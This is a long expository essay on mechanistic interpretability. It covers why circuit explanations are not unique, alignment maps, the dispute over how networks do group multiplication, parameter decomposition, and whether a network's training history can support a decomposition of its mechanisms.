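Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, a 2026 paper, proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with the size of the model that some very different sets of connections must add up to nearly the same final activations. If the model's answer scores far enough above the alternatives, the small differences in activations don't change the answer.

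Different circuits may still carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of copying that induction heads do, in which a model continues a sequence from earlier in the text. They used an automatic method that repeatedly removes the least important connections. They ran it on five Pythia models, with tokens of different frequencies in the training data, and obtained 75 circuits.

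The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and contained different connections, but this does not necessarily mean that the mechanisms were separate. Connections found only for one group of tokens also improved performance on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search with the same kind of tokens also produced different circuits. The researchers suggest that a model has redundant pathways, and that small differences in the data determine which ones the search keeps.

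To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the text when given one cue and to give a memorized answer when given another. They used ablations to confirm that six of these models relied on different components for the two rules. The same tests then found different circuits and different computations. The study did not look for specialization within a component, where a difference between rare and common tokens might still exist.

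Interchangeable circuits give little support to premise 3. Two sets of connections can each be enough to perform a task, and they conflict only if someone claims that one of them is the model's whole mechanism. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and obtained circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of a chosen group of neurons in models from three families, and found that alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

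*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example in which interventions rule out all but one of the circuits that fit a network. The network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. The circuit with only $A$ reproduces the network's outputs perfectly, as do the circuit with only $B$ and the circuit with both. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$. If $X$ is 1 and $A$ is forced to 0, the network still outputs 1, because $B$ is intact, but the circuit with only $A$ outputs 0. Forcing $B$ to 0 instead rules out the circuit with only $B$ in the same way. This leaves the circuit with both nodes, which a preference for small circuits would have rejected.

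### Aligning any algorithm with any network

Tests by intervention can also be too easy to pass. An algorithm's intermediate results need not sit in separate neurons, so researchers often transform a layer's activations first and then swap some of the new coordinates. They call the transformation an alignment map and usually train it to make the swaps succeed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

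- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task.

Roughly, if a layer's activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can look up what the algorithm would have computed for that input. Since every possible output has some activation that produces it, the map can also turn a swapped state into an activation that gives the required answer. The map then computes the algorithm itself, so the alignment gives almost no information about the network.

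Sutter and colleagues found that nonlinear maps aligning an algorithm with a network can be learned in practice, even when the network doesn't perform the task. In one test, a text introduces Juana and Kristi and then has Kristi give something to someone, and the model should predict "Juana". The algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second and chooses the other person. The researchers aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained Pythia models that had random weights.

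Limiting the maps makes alignment informative again. A linear map allows only rotations and reflections of the activations, which fits the assumption that features are directions. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, linear maps aligned two of the algorithms well in the early layers and much less well in the third, while nonlinear maps did not show this difference. In the largest Pythia model tested, an eight-layer nonlinear map aligned almost perfectly at every checkpoint. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

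Checkpoints help modestly here, because an alignment that appears along with the ability is more believable than one that was there from the start. But testing a copy of the model with random weights would also have exposed the problem with the eight-layer map. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps but admit they can't formally justify this. Linear maps may also partly learn the task, since they sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy.

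Requiring a map to work on new kinds of input may be safer, since this assumes less about how the network represents things. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a map learned from limited data will work on such inputs, and a nonlinear map that Sutter and colleagues tested failed on names that were not in its training data. But neither restriction guarantees a single answer. Méloux and colleagues found their 159 placements by looking at neurons directly, without a learned map.

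### The dispute over group multiplication

Two teams studied the same kind of small network and reached different conclusions about how it works. The network's task is to multiply permutations of five objects. A permutation is a way of reordering the objects, and five objects have 120 of them. Multiplying two permutations means carrying out one after the other, and the permutations together with this operation form a group. The network takes two permutations, passes them through one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and scores each of the 120 possible answers.

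Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to every permutation in such a way that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. On their account, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer $c$ by

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

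The trace, written tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It is largest when $c = ab$, because the product is then the identity matrix. The network the researchers studied in most detail used only two of the group's basic representations, and the formula for these two explained 84.8% of the variance in its scores. When they kept only that part of the scores, the test loss fell by 70%, which suggests that the rest was noise.

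Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They argue that neurons test whether the answer belongs to certain sets of permutations, called cosets.

For example, suppose two shuffles rearrange five cards in places 1 to 5, and the second shuffle sends the card in place p to place 5. Card 1 ends up in place 5 exactly when the first shuffle moves it to place p. The five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. A neuron takes the value of place p and subtracts the value of the place where the first shuffle puts card 1. If the result isn't 0, card 1 does not end up in place 5. ReLU turns negative results into 0, so another neuron with the opposite signs detects those. Neurons like these for all 25 combinations of card and final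 place are enough to identify the combined shuffle.

Stander and colleagues had good evidence for this account. They trained 128 networks on five objects and 100 on six, and the activations of over 99.2% of the neurons clustered by coset. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks for five objects. As the account predicts, flipping the sign of one input's contribution to the neurons reduced accuracy to 0, while flipping both left it at 100%. Stander and colleagues argued that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence also fits the coset account, because a network that counts shared cosets would produce scores that correlate with the trace.

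Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described real properties of the neurons but had missed how the neurons work together. For inputs $x$ and $y$ and a candidate answer $z$, they found groups of neurons that together compute

$$-\sum_{b,\, b' \in \mathcal{B}} b^\top \rho(z)\, b' \;\mathrm{ReLU}\big(b^\top \rho(x)\, a - a^\top \rho(y)\, b'\big)$$

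Here $a$ is a fixed vector, and $\mathcal{B}$ is a set of vectors that the matrices $\rho$ permute. In the main case, $\mathcal{B}$ has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, so there are 25 pairs $(b, b')$ and the network needs at least one neuron for each. The term $b^\top \rho(x)\, a$ is made of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues found. It also takes at most five values and is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues proved that an input's contribution to a neuron has both properties exactly when it has this form.

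Their account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The common one needs 25 neurons, while the rare one needs 100 because its smallest set of vectors has ten members instead of five.

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues asked how much each one allows us to prove about a network's accuracy. They built an idealized network that follows the account exactly and calculated how far the correct answer leads the others. They then calculated the largest change in this lead that the differences between the idealized and real weights could cause. If the lead is larger than that change, the real network must also be right. A good account lets us guarantee a high accuracy in less time than it takes to try all 14,400 pairs of inputs.

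For 45 of 100 networks, the new account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, and checking it took about a third of the time. The coset account never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%. Chughtai and colleagues' account had left the ReLU step unexplained, and Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from it either. Wu and colleagues treat a high guarantee as strong evidence for an account but a low one as only weak evidence against it, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices that may be too pessimistic. They claim to understand only about half of the networks. In many of the others, they found specific departures from the formula, such as missing pairs of vectors.

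Wu and colleagues also repeated the earlier interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group these numbers form has no smaller groups inside it that could supply useful cosets, yet every intervention changed performance in the same direction as before. The interventions therefore could not show that a network uses cosets, although a different result would have been evidence against this.

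Both of the original teams studied training. Chughtai and colleagues saw their network learn one representation around epoch 250 and the other around epoch 50,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). They also found that the representations a network learned, and their order, varied between runs. Stander and colleagues saw one neuron's activations cluster more tightly around cosets between steps 100,000 and 130,000. Each team's observations fit its own account, but neurons of the kind Wu and colleagues describe would produce both patterns as they formed. The better account came from a closer reading of the finished weights, not from these training records.

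### Clocks and pizzas

Adding numbers modulo $p$, as we add hours on a clock, is also a group operation. Chughtai and colleagues point out that an algorithm already known from such networks is a special case of theirs, in which the matrices are rotations. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues later called it the clock and found a second algorithm, which they called the pizza. Both place the numbers around a circle. For a frequency $\omega$, they score a candidate answer $c$ to $a + b$ in proportion to

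$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(\omega(a + b - c)\big), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{\omega(a - b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(\omega(a + b - c)\big)$$

The clock algorithm adds the two numbers' angles. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and doubles its angle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 2 and 4 is in the direction of 3, and doubling that angle gives 6. But 2 and 8 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. A pizza network therefore needs several circles with different frequencies.

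The clock and pizza algorithms are two ways of performing one task, which different networks may use. People often cite them as an example of ambiguity in interpretability, but they are not two accounts that fit the same network equally well. We can use the scores to tell them apart, because if we change $a$ and $b$ but keep their sum the same, a clock's scores stay the same while a pizza's rise and fall.

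*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) unifies such solutions by describing trained networks as using an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from 0 to 14 by its remainders when divided by 3 and by 5. A prime $p$ can't be split into smaller factors in this way, but groups of neurons can respond to approximate cosets, and several groups combined can pick out the answer. At this more abstract level, a clock and a pizza can be the same algorithm, although they still combine their two inputs differently.

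The networks in Wu and colleagues' test with the number 53 may use approximate cosets. If so, a looser version of the coset account might be true of them, and the interventions would have been less misleading than they seemed.

### Splitting the weights into components

Most of these methods look for features or circuits in a network's activations. Parameter decomposition divides up the weights themselves. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the reason: if gradient descent writes mechanisms into the weights, it is natural to look for them there. The method treats the full list of weights as a sum of components,

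$$w = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C$$

The original version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, trains the components so that they add up to the network's weights, only a few are needed to process any one input, and each is simple. A component is simplest when it has rank one, meaning that it depends on only one direction in a layer's input and affects only one direction in the layer's output.

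Adding up to the weights is a weak requirement by itself. A layer that passes on two numbers unchanged can be split in at least two ways:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\ -\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

All four components have rank one. If only one of the two numbers is nonzero at a time, the split into single entries needs one component per input and the split into halves needs two, so the method favors single entries. If the two numbers are always either equal or opposite, it favors the halves. The weights are the same in both cases, so the favored split depends on the data.

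The goals also settle whether a network with the single weight 2 adds $x$ to $x$ or subtracts $x$ from $3x$. The weight could be split into components of 1 and 1, or 3 and −1, but a single component of 2 is enough. That answer depends on a decision to prefer fewer parts, which doesn't come from the network.

According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the attribution-based method recovers the known mechanisms of toy networks, including networks with features in superposition and mechanisms spread across layers. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, uses rank-one components and learns to predict which of them matter for each input. During training it randomly removes or weakens the components predicted not to matter, so it needs less compute than the earlier method and is less sensitive to its settings.

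Random removal may miss components that cancel each other. Suppose a decomposition includes a useless component and its exact negative. The network works with both or neither, but fails if we remove only one. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* therefore introduces adversarial parameter decomposition, which searches for the removals that do the most damage and trains the components to withstand them. According to the review, the resulting components only partly withstand these removals, and the method has reached models with about 100 million parameters, much smaller than the models for which researchers have published large sets of autoencoders.

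Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the computation needed to decompose a network by looking only for components that process chosen inputs and grouping everything else into one large component. They extracted the part of a small transformer that handles CSS, the language that sets the style of web pages, with about 7% of the computation that a full decomposition took. In a larger transformer, they removed and rewired memorized sequences with negligible effects on other inputs. They also report that their method recovers reproducible circuits.

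These successes make it less likely that the final weights leave a network's mechanisms entirely undetermined. But researchers still have to choose the data, how much error to tolerate, and how to balance having fewer components against having simpler ones. A rival method reconstructs the gradients for individual examples instead of the weights, and may divide a network differently. Even components that a method finds repeatedly may be the wrong ones, and the same is true of dictionary entries.

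### Whether one account is needed

Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that several explanations may be acceptable if each predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. They give the example of a dispute about alignment maps. Critics argued that swapping activations can switch on a pathway the network doesn't normally use, and so give a false picture of its mechanism. Defenders replied, in part, that their explanations still worked for predicting and controlling the model's behaviour. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

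The reply is convincing for accounts that predict the same result for every possible experiment, but less so for accounts that have only passed the same tests so far. The $U$ and $V$ interpretations of the XOR circuit predict the same output for every input, but editing $V$ would change the output under only one of them. An engineer who wants to control the output this way needs to know which interpretation is right, and can find out with a patch.

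The purpose of an explanation also affects how much disagreement is tolerable. *Explanation Multiplicity* considers explanations in regulatory filings. If reasonable choices of method produce circuits that behave differently, a developer could file whichever one looked best, and a regulator who saw only that circuit could not know about the others.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that people who do want a single explanation can get one just by preferring the simplest. It seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation because it has one more neuron, and simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They suggest requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states and to give causal reasons for leaving anything out, or testing it against several independent criteria. These proposals would all require more analysis of the finished network, and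 none uses its training history.

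## How the order of learning can support a decomposition

In the dispute over group multiplication, each team's training record fitted its own account, so the records could not show which account was right. By Bayes' rule, the history $H$ of a network with final weights $w$ favours one of two rival decompositions, $A$ and $B$, only if

$$P(H \mid A, w) \neq P(H \mid B, w)$$

and it then favours the one that makes the history more probable, at least for a researcher who hasn't worked out everything that follows from the weights.

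Suppose two attention heads begin to work between the same two checkpoints, and a researcher wants to know whether they form one circuit or do unrelated jobs. If heads in one circuit start together 90% of the time and unrelated heads 30% of the time, the observation triples the odds that these two form one circuit, raising a prior probability of 50% to 75%. But if unrelated heads start together 80% of the time, because much of the network forms in that period, the same observation raises the probability only to 53%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on both rates. These are facts about how networks generally learn, and the record of a single run doesn't contain them.

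### Four kinds of developmental inference

Researchers draw at least four kinds of conclusion about a network's parts from its training, and each relies on a different assumption.

| What happens | Conclusion | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y appear together. | X and Y form a unit. | Unrelated parts rarely appear at the same time. |
| X appears before Y. | X is a precondition of Y. | Y would not have formed without X. |
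| X remains after its use has ended. | X is a by-product. | X has not acquired another use. |
| Suppressing X during training stops Y from forming. | X is a cause of Y. | The suppression affected nothing else that Y needs. |

Shared timing is weak evidence that components belong together if much of the network forms at once. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) tracked features across checkpoints and found that most begin to form around the same point, with more complex ones following later. A single sudden change can also involve several parts. An induction head and the earlier head it relies on carry out five steps. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) groups these steps into three interacting subcircuits, which together produce one sudden change. Treating everything in that change as a unit would correctly identify the circuit as a whole but miss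 its subcircuits.

Different timing is better evidence that two parts are separate. If a checkpoint contains X but not Y, X can exist without Y, at least at that stage of training. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv et al., 2023) examines a steep fall in the loss of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. The fall, between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, consisted of two changes that together looked like one event. First, some attention heads began to link grammatically related words, and then the model began to pass difficult tests of grammar.

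This order doesn't show that the heads made the grammatical ability possible. Networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, so two unrelated parts might appear in the same order in every run because one is easier to learn. Even if the network needed one part to learn another, the finished network may work without the earlier part. Saphra gives a biological example in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, an essay about the BERT study. Webbing may evolve for gliding before an animal has wings, and a biologist who found it useless for flying could wrongly conclude that it had never mattered. Ablating a finished network cannot reveal that a part was needed only during training, but a training record might.

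By-products of training can be hard to identify. Biderman and colleagues give the example of neurons that respond to only one class of output, which researchers once hoped would make networks easy to interpret. These neurons turned out to harm performance, and a later study explained them as remnants of early training, so the evidence from performance and from training agreed. However, an ablation can mislead if another part cancels a useless one, because removing either part alone then does damage. Chen and colleagues raise a possibility of this kind, in which a part no longer serves a purpose but belongs to subnetworks that generate and cancel information. If a training record showed that the part's original function had moved elsewhere, a researcher would have a reason to look for the component that cancels it, and could test the idea by removing both from the finished network.

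A component may lose one function during training and gain another. The training record may show when an attention head stopped performing its first function, but a researcher still has to check what the head does in the final network.

Suppressing X during training provides stronger evidence than only observing training, because the researcher can experimentally test whether Y still forms when the loss includes a penalty on X. But the penalty may also affect something related to X. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their experiment suppressing grammatical attention in BERT. They reply that their penalty was narrowly targeted, and that grammatical ability still came after grammatical attention when they changed the timing, but they claim only that the cause is this attention pattern or something closely associated with it.

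Even a perfectly targeted penalty produces a second network with different weights, whose training history is not part of $H$. The result is evidence about the original network only if the two would have learned in much the same way. It may also show that X was needed to learn Y without showing that the original network still uses X to perform Y. Chen and colleagues note that a model trained without grammatical attention eventually learns other ways to represent some of what it had missed.

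### A network that learns to copy two numbers

We can calculate the whole training history of some very simple networks and see what it adds. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the equations of gradient descent for networks with several layers but no nonlinear functions. The following example builds on their analysis.

A network with two layers of weights has to copy two uncorrelated numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Both average zero, but $x_1$ has a variance of 4 and $x_2$ a variance of 1, so $x_1$ is typically twice as far from zero. Let each number start with its own route through the network, with an incoming weight $p$ and an outgoing weight $q$. The network then returns $pq$ times the number. Call this product the strength $a$, which has to reach 1. For an input of variance $v$, the average loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}v(1-pq)^2$,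 and gradient descent with very small steps follows

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = v\,q\,(1-a), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = v\,p\,(1-a)$$

If $p$ and $q$ start out equal, they stay equal, and the strength changes at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2va(1-a)$$

Let all the weights start at 0.1, so that both strengths start at 0.01. The solution is then

$$a(t) = \frac{1}{1 + 99\,e^{-2vt}}$$

which reaches one half at $t = \ln 99/(2v)$. The network has half learned $x_1$ at time 0.57 and $x_2$ at time 2.30. At time 1 it returns 97% of $x_1$ and only 7% of $x_2$.

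After training, the network returns both numbers in full, and nothing in its overall computation distinguishes them. It copies every combination of them equally well, including their sum and difference. We can therefore describe it as copying $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately (decomposition $A$), or as copying their sum and difference separately and then recombining them (decomposition $B$). Parameter decomposition requires choosing between these two ways of splitting the identity matrix.

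Examining the hidden neurons does not settle the choice between $A$ and $B$ either. Saxe and colleagues show that the data determine the hidden layer only up to a rotation, which depends on the starting weights. For some starting weights, one neuron carries $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and the other $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, although the network still learns $x_1$ at time 0.57 and $x_2$ at time 2.30. Someone would then choose $A$ from the training record alone, but probably $B$ from the neurons alone.

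A defender of developmental inference can argue that the training history separates two parts that the finished computation does not. At time 1 the network could copy $x_1$ but could barely copy $x_2$. It could not copy the sum as a unit, since the input $(1, 1)$ produced about $(0.97, 0.07)$. Only $A$ divides the network into parts that grew independently.

A sceptic can reply that the data already contained this division. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, would have picked out $x_1$ and $x_2$ before training began. If the variances had been equal, the network would have learned every combination at the same speed, and the history would have shown no division. A second objection is that the history is equally likely under $A$ and $B$, because the equations, given the data and the starting weights, produce the same history whichever way we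 describe the finished network. The likelihoods differ only if $A$ includes a claim about how the network learned.

I find the sceptic's reply convincing for this network, but it depends on calculating the effect of the data. Nobody can do this for a language model and its training text. There, a record of what the model learned and when might be the easiest way to find divisions in the data. The data also don't always determine the order. If $x_2$ started with a strength of 0.25 instead of 0.01, the network would half learn it at time 0.55, slightly before $x_1$. A researcher would then need the starting weights or a checkpoint to get the order right, although the division into $x_1$ and $x_2$ would be the same.

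The example also shows how an inference from order can fail. The network always learns $x_1$ first when both strengths start at 0.01, but learning $x_1$ is not a precondition for learning $x_2$. The two routes don't interact, so if we removed $x_1$ from the training data, the network would still be halfway through learning $x_2$ at time 2.30.

Networks that compute the same function can differ in the order they learn it, depending on how many layers they have. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli trained networks to predict the properties of items such as a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. A network with two layers of weights learned broad distinctions, such as animal or plant, before finer ones, such as bird or fish. It learned a distinction sooner if the distinction had a larger singular value, which means that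 it accounted for more of the pattern in the data. A network with one layer can compute the same function, but it learns all the distinctions at about the same time. For example, according to their equations, if two distinctions have singular values of 4 and 1 and starting strengths of 0.01, a two-layer network has half learned them at times 0.75 and 2.30, while a one-layer network has half learned both at about 0.7.

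In the network with canaries and salmon, unlike the copying network, the final weights contain much of the same information as the history. The broad distinctions still have larger singular values in the finished function, so a researcher could calculate those values from the weights and work out which distinctions the network learned first. Something similar may be true of OpenFold, a large network that predicts the shapes of proteins. According to Biderman and colleagues, it seems to learn the dimensions of space one after another, and its early predictions are close to the best possible flattened versions of its final ones. A researcher could compute those flattened versions from the final predictions, without an earlier checkpoint.

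Saxe and colleagues also found that a network may predict for a while that salmon can fly, because it has learned what animals have in common but not yet how birds differ from fish. The prediction is a sum of contributions from several distinctions, all of which grow during training, and it later fades because the last contribution to grow is negative. Someone who saw only the prediction rise and fall might wrongly conclude that training had built a mechanism and then dismantled it.

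These results are for linear networks. In 2013, Saxe and colleagues found that a nonlinear network had similar learning curves on one such task, but cautioned that the similarity probably depends on the task.

### The developmental interpretability programme

Hoogland and colleagues proposed a much more ambitious use of training history in 2023. They wanted the basic units for understanding a network to be phase transitions, their term for sudden changes in training, rather than the features and circuits of a finished model. Researchers would study each transition separately and then combine the results into an account of the final network.

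They gave three reasons for concentrating on phase transitions. Researchers had already found several, including the formation of induction heads. Transitions should also be easy to detect, because measurable quantities change sharply. Finally, they may be much the same in different networks. The researchers hoped that networks share universal structures, just as individual mice have organs that fit together in the same way. If so, studying many networks could provide the rates that a developmental inference needs. But researchers would then have less need for any particular network's training record, because they could apply what they already knew about networks of its type.

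The proposal takes its definition of a phase transition from singular learning theory, in which a learner spreads its confidence over many possible weight settings in proportion to how well they explain the data. As data accumulate, its confidence can shift suddenly from one region of settings to another that offers a better trade-off between accuracy and complexity. A training run instead follows a single list of weights. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles a single particle, for which physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition. They still conjecture that most sudden changes in training are transitions in the theory's sense, because the shape of the loss determines both kinds of change. They had checked the details by hand only for small models of superposition.

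The comparison most relevant to decomposition comes from logic. Under the Curry-Howard correspondence, certain simple programs are also proofs, and each program can be identified with a transcript of how it was built from basic elements by fixed rules. For example, a program that swaps the two items in a pair is also a proof that "A and B" implies "B and A". The program takes the second item, takes the first, and joins them, and the proof follows the same steps. Hoogland and colleagues want to treat a network's phase transitions as similar steps. The network's underlying program would then consist of the transcript of its transitions, which gives its form, and less universal learned knowledge, which gives its content.

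The comparison doesn't show that we need the training history. In the logical case, the finished program contains a readable transcript of its own construction. Networks differ because two training runs with different histories can end at the same weights. If a network's transitions did leave a readable transcript in its weights, checkpoints would be convenient but not necessary. If they didn't, we would need a separate argument that the lost transcript describes how the finished network works.

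Hoogland and colleagues were frank about how the programme could fail. They listed four possibilities:

- **Too infrequent.** Only a few important structures, such as induction heads, form in phase transitions, and the network acquires almost everything else gradually.
- **Too frequent.** Transitions happen almost constantly in some part of the weights, with no good way to pick out those that matter.
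- **Too large.** Many transitions involve most of the network and can't be simplified, so researchers have to interpret the whole network again each time.
- **Too isolated.** Important structures do form in transitions, but there is no meaningful way to combine them into an account of the final network.

Each of these would also undermine premise 5. If transitions are too rare, most parts have no clear date. If they are too frequent, shared timing means little. If they are too large, they do not separate one part from another. The fourth possibility is the most worrying for decomposition, because researchers could date every part correctly and still not know how the parts work together.

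Some researchers thought there was substantial evidence against transitions being too large. Networks can learn well even when their weights are restricted to a small number of directions, and a classifier with $k$ categories tends to learn mostly within $k$ slowly changing directions. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a single direction can involve every weight in the network. For example, adding 0.01 to each of a million weights is a move in one direction, but it isn't a local change. The researchers also cite the success of pruning, which removes many of a network's weights with little loss of performance. Pruning is more relevant because it concerns how many weights matter, though the remaining weights may still be spread throughout the network.

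The main early doubt was whether phase transitions are common. *Announcing Timaeus*, which introduced the research organization behind the programme in October 2023, called the lack of an established answer the strongest critique the organization knew of. One reader replied that large networks clearly show S-shaped loss curves, but that these need not be phase transitions in the physicist's sense. The copying network supports this distinction, because its strengths follow a smooth equation but can look as if they jump. If $x_2$ started at a strength of one millionth, it would take 5.8 units of time to reach 10% and then only 2.2 more to reach 90%. Chen and colleagues also allow that the sudden changes they observed might vanish with a different architecture or training settings.

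*Timaeus's First Four Months* reported that, by February 2024, new research had significantly reduced uncertainty about how common transitions are and whether researchers can detect them. The programme has also broadened. According to Barez and colleagues, its central claim is that the developmental process can explain many properties that are hard to analyse at a single checkpoint. One question they list for the programme is whether capabilities develop through phase transitions.

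Some of the programme's aims do not depend on premise 5. Hoogland and colleagues wanted to detect when a network's structure changes, find the weights involved, and use this to decide when and where to apply other interpretability tools. Developers might then be able to stop a training run as a dangerous ability forms. In a comment on the proposal, Vanessa Kosoy called the programme one of the most interesting in AI alignment but doubted that it should centre on phase transitions. She thought explaining how networks generalize was more important, and that the theory still lacked a link between its ideal learner and gradient descent. Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote the proposal, guessed in another comment that the information needed to understand a structure is present at the transition itself, so researchers wouldn't have to replay training step by step. If he is right, a few well-chosen checkpoints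 may be almost as useful as a full record.

### What comparison across models adds

It takes a comparison of networks from several training runs to learn how often unrelated parts appear together, or how often an easier part precedes a harder one that doesn't need it. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra uses the tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird whose eggs have patterns unique to each individual, to explain what such comparisons can and can't do. European scientists assumed that the patterns were camouflage, but the naturalist Charles Swynnerton suggested that they work like watermarks, helping the bird tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, a brood parasite.

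Saphra distinguishes observational, correlational and causal evidence, and says that each can either include development or leave it out. The camouflage theory rested on observing eggs. The evidence for the watermark theory is more varied:

- Birds that parasites favour as hosts have more individual markings than other nesting birds.
- Egg patterns are more elaborate in Africa and Australia, where brood parasitism has a long history, than in Europe, where its history is shorter.
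- When a host species spreads to an island without parasites, its eggs gradually lose their intricate markings.

Saphra treats the continents as checkpoints in an arms race between parasites and hosts, but the comparison uses living birds rather than a record of their ancestors. A researcher without checkpoints could similarly compare finished networks that trained for different lengths of time, although the networks, like the continents, might differ in other ways too.

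Saphra's main example from AI is grammatical attention in BERT. Earlier researchers had found heads that link a verb to its subject or object, and shown that removing these heads does more damage than removing others. Saphra and her colleagues then compared 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. They found no significant correlation between how closely a model's attention followed grammar and either its loss or its score on grammar tests. She likens the advantage of varying random seeds to that of adoption studies in genetics, which help separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing.

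Saphra suggests that the models may have varied too little for an effect to show, so this result may be weaker evidence against the importance of these heads than it seems. Another possible explanation is that all 25 finished models had more grammatical attention than they needed, so small differences in the amount did not affect their scores, even if none of them could do without it. When Chen and colleagues encouraged this attention during training, grammatical ability appeared before the attention had finished developing, which suggests that a model needs only a certain amount of it.

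Checkpoints are useful here because a model in training passes through stages with almost no grammatical attention, which a set of finished models may not include. In three further runs, grammatical attention rose sharply about 20,000 steps into training, and grammar scores jumped soon afterwards. This order alone was weak evidence of a causal link, because the model might simply have taken longer to learn one than the other, as with $x_1$ and $x_2$. Saphra accepts that the order could not guarantee a causal link, and she and her colleagues went on to intervene in training.

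Biderman and colleagues point out that studying a phenomenon across random seeds means treating the details of each seed as noise. They cite a finding that the heads most responsible for telling word senses apart are in different layers in different seeds. Averaging over seeds could therefore show that models of a certain type use such heads without showing which heads a particular model uses, and a decomposition of that model has to include those details.

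To estimate the rates for a developmental inference, researchers would need checkpoints from many networks whose decompositions they already knew independently. They could then count how often parts of one circuit appear together and how often unrelated parts do. This is feasible for small networks. Biderman and colleagues describe a study that trained hundreds of small models and related their attention patterns to their behavior on unfamiliar inputs. It would be much harder for large language models, because researchers have not agreed on a decomposition of even one that they could check the inference against.

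## Measuring stages of training from the shape of the loss

Researchers usually work out when parts of a network formed by tracking something they already understand, such as how strongly an attention head attends to the previous token. This can miss structures nobody thought to look for. The local learning coefficient, which measures how degenerate the loss is around given weights, can be used without first understanding the network's mechanisms. Singular learning theory also predicts how the coefficient should change as a model learns.

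### The free energy formula

The prediction concerns the theory's Bayesian learner, which starts with a prior $\varphi(w)$, the plausibility it gives each weight setting before any data. After $n$ examples with average loss $L_n(w)$, its confidence in a setting is proportional to $e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)$. The free energy of a region $W$ of weight settings is

$$F_n(W) = -\log \int_W e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

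A region whose free energy is lower by 1 holds about 2.7 times as much of the learner's confidence. When $n$ is large,

$$F_n(W) \approx n L_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n + c$$

where $w^*$ is the best setting in the region, $\lambda$ is its local learning coefficient and $c$ collects smaller terms. The first term measures accuracy. The second comes from volume. Settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$ contribute almost nothing to the integral, and the volume of the remaining ones shrinks roughly as $(1/n)^\lambda$. Minus the logarithm of that is $\lambda \log n$.

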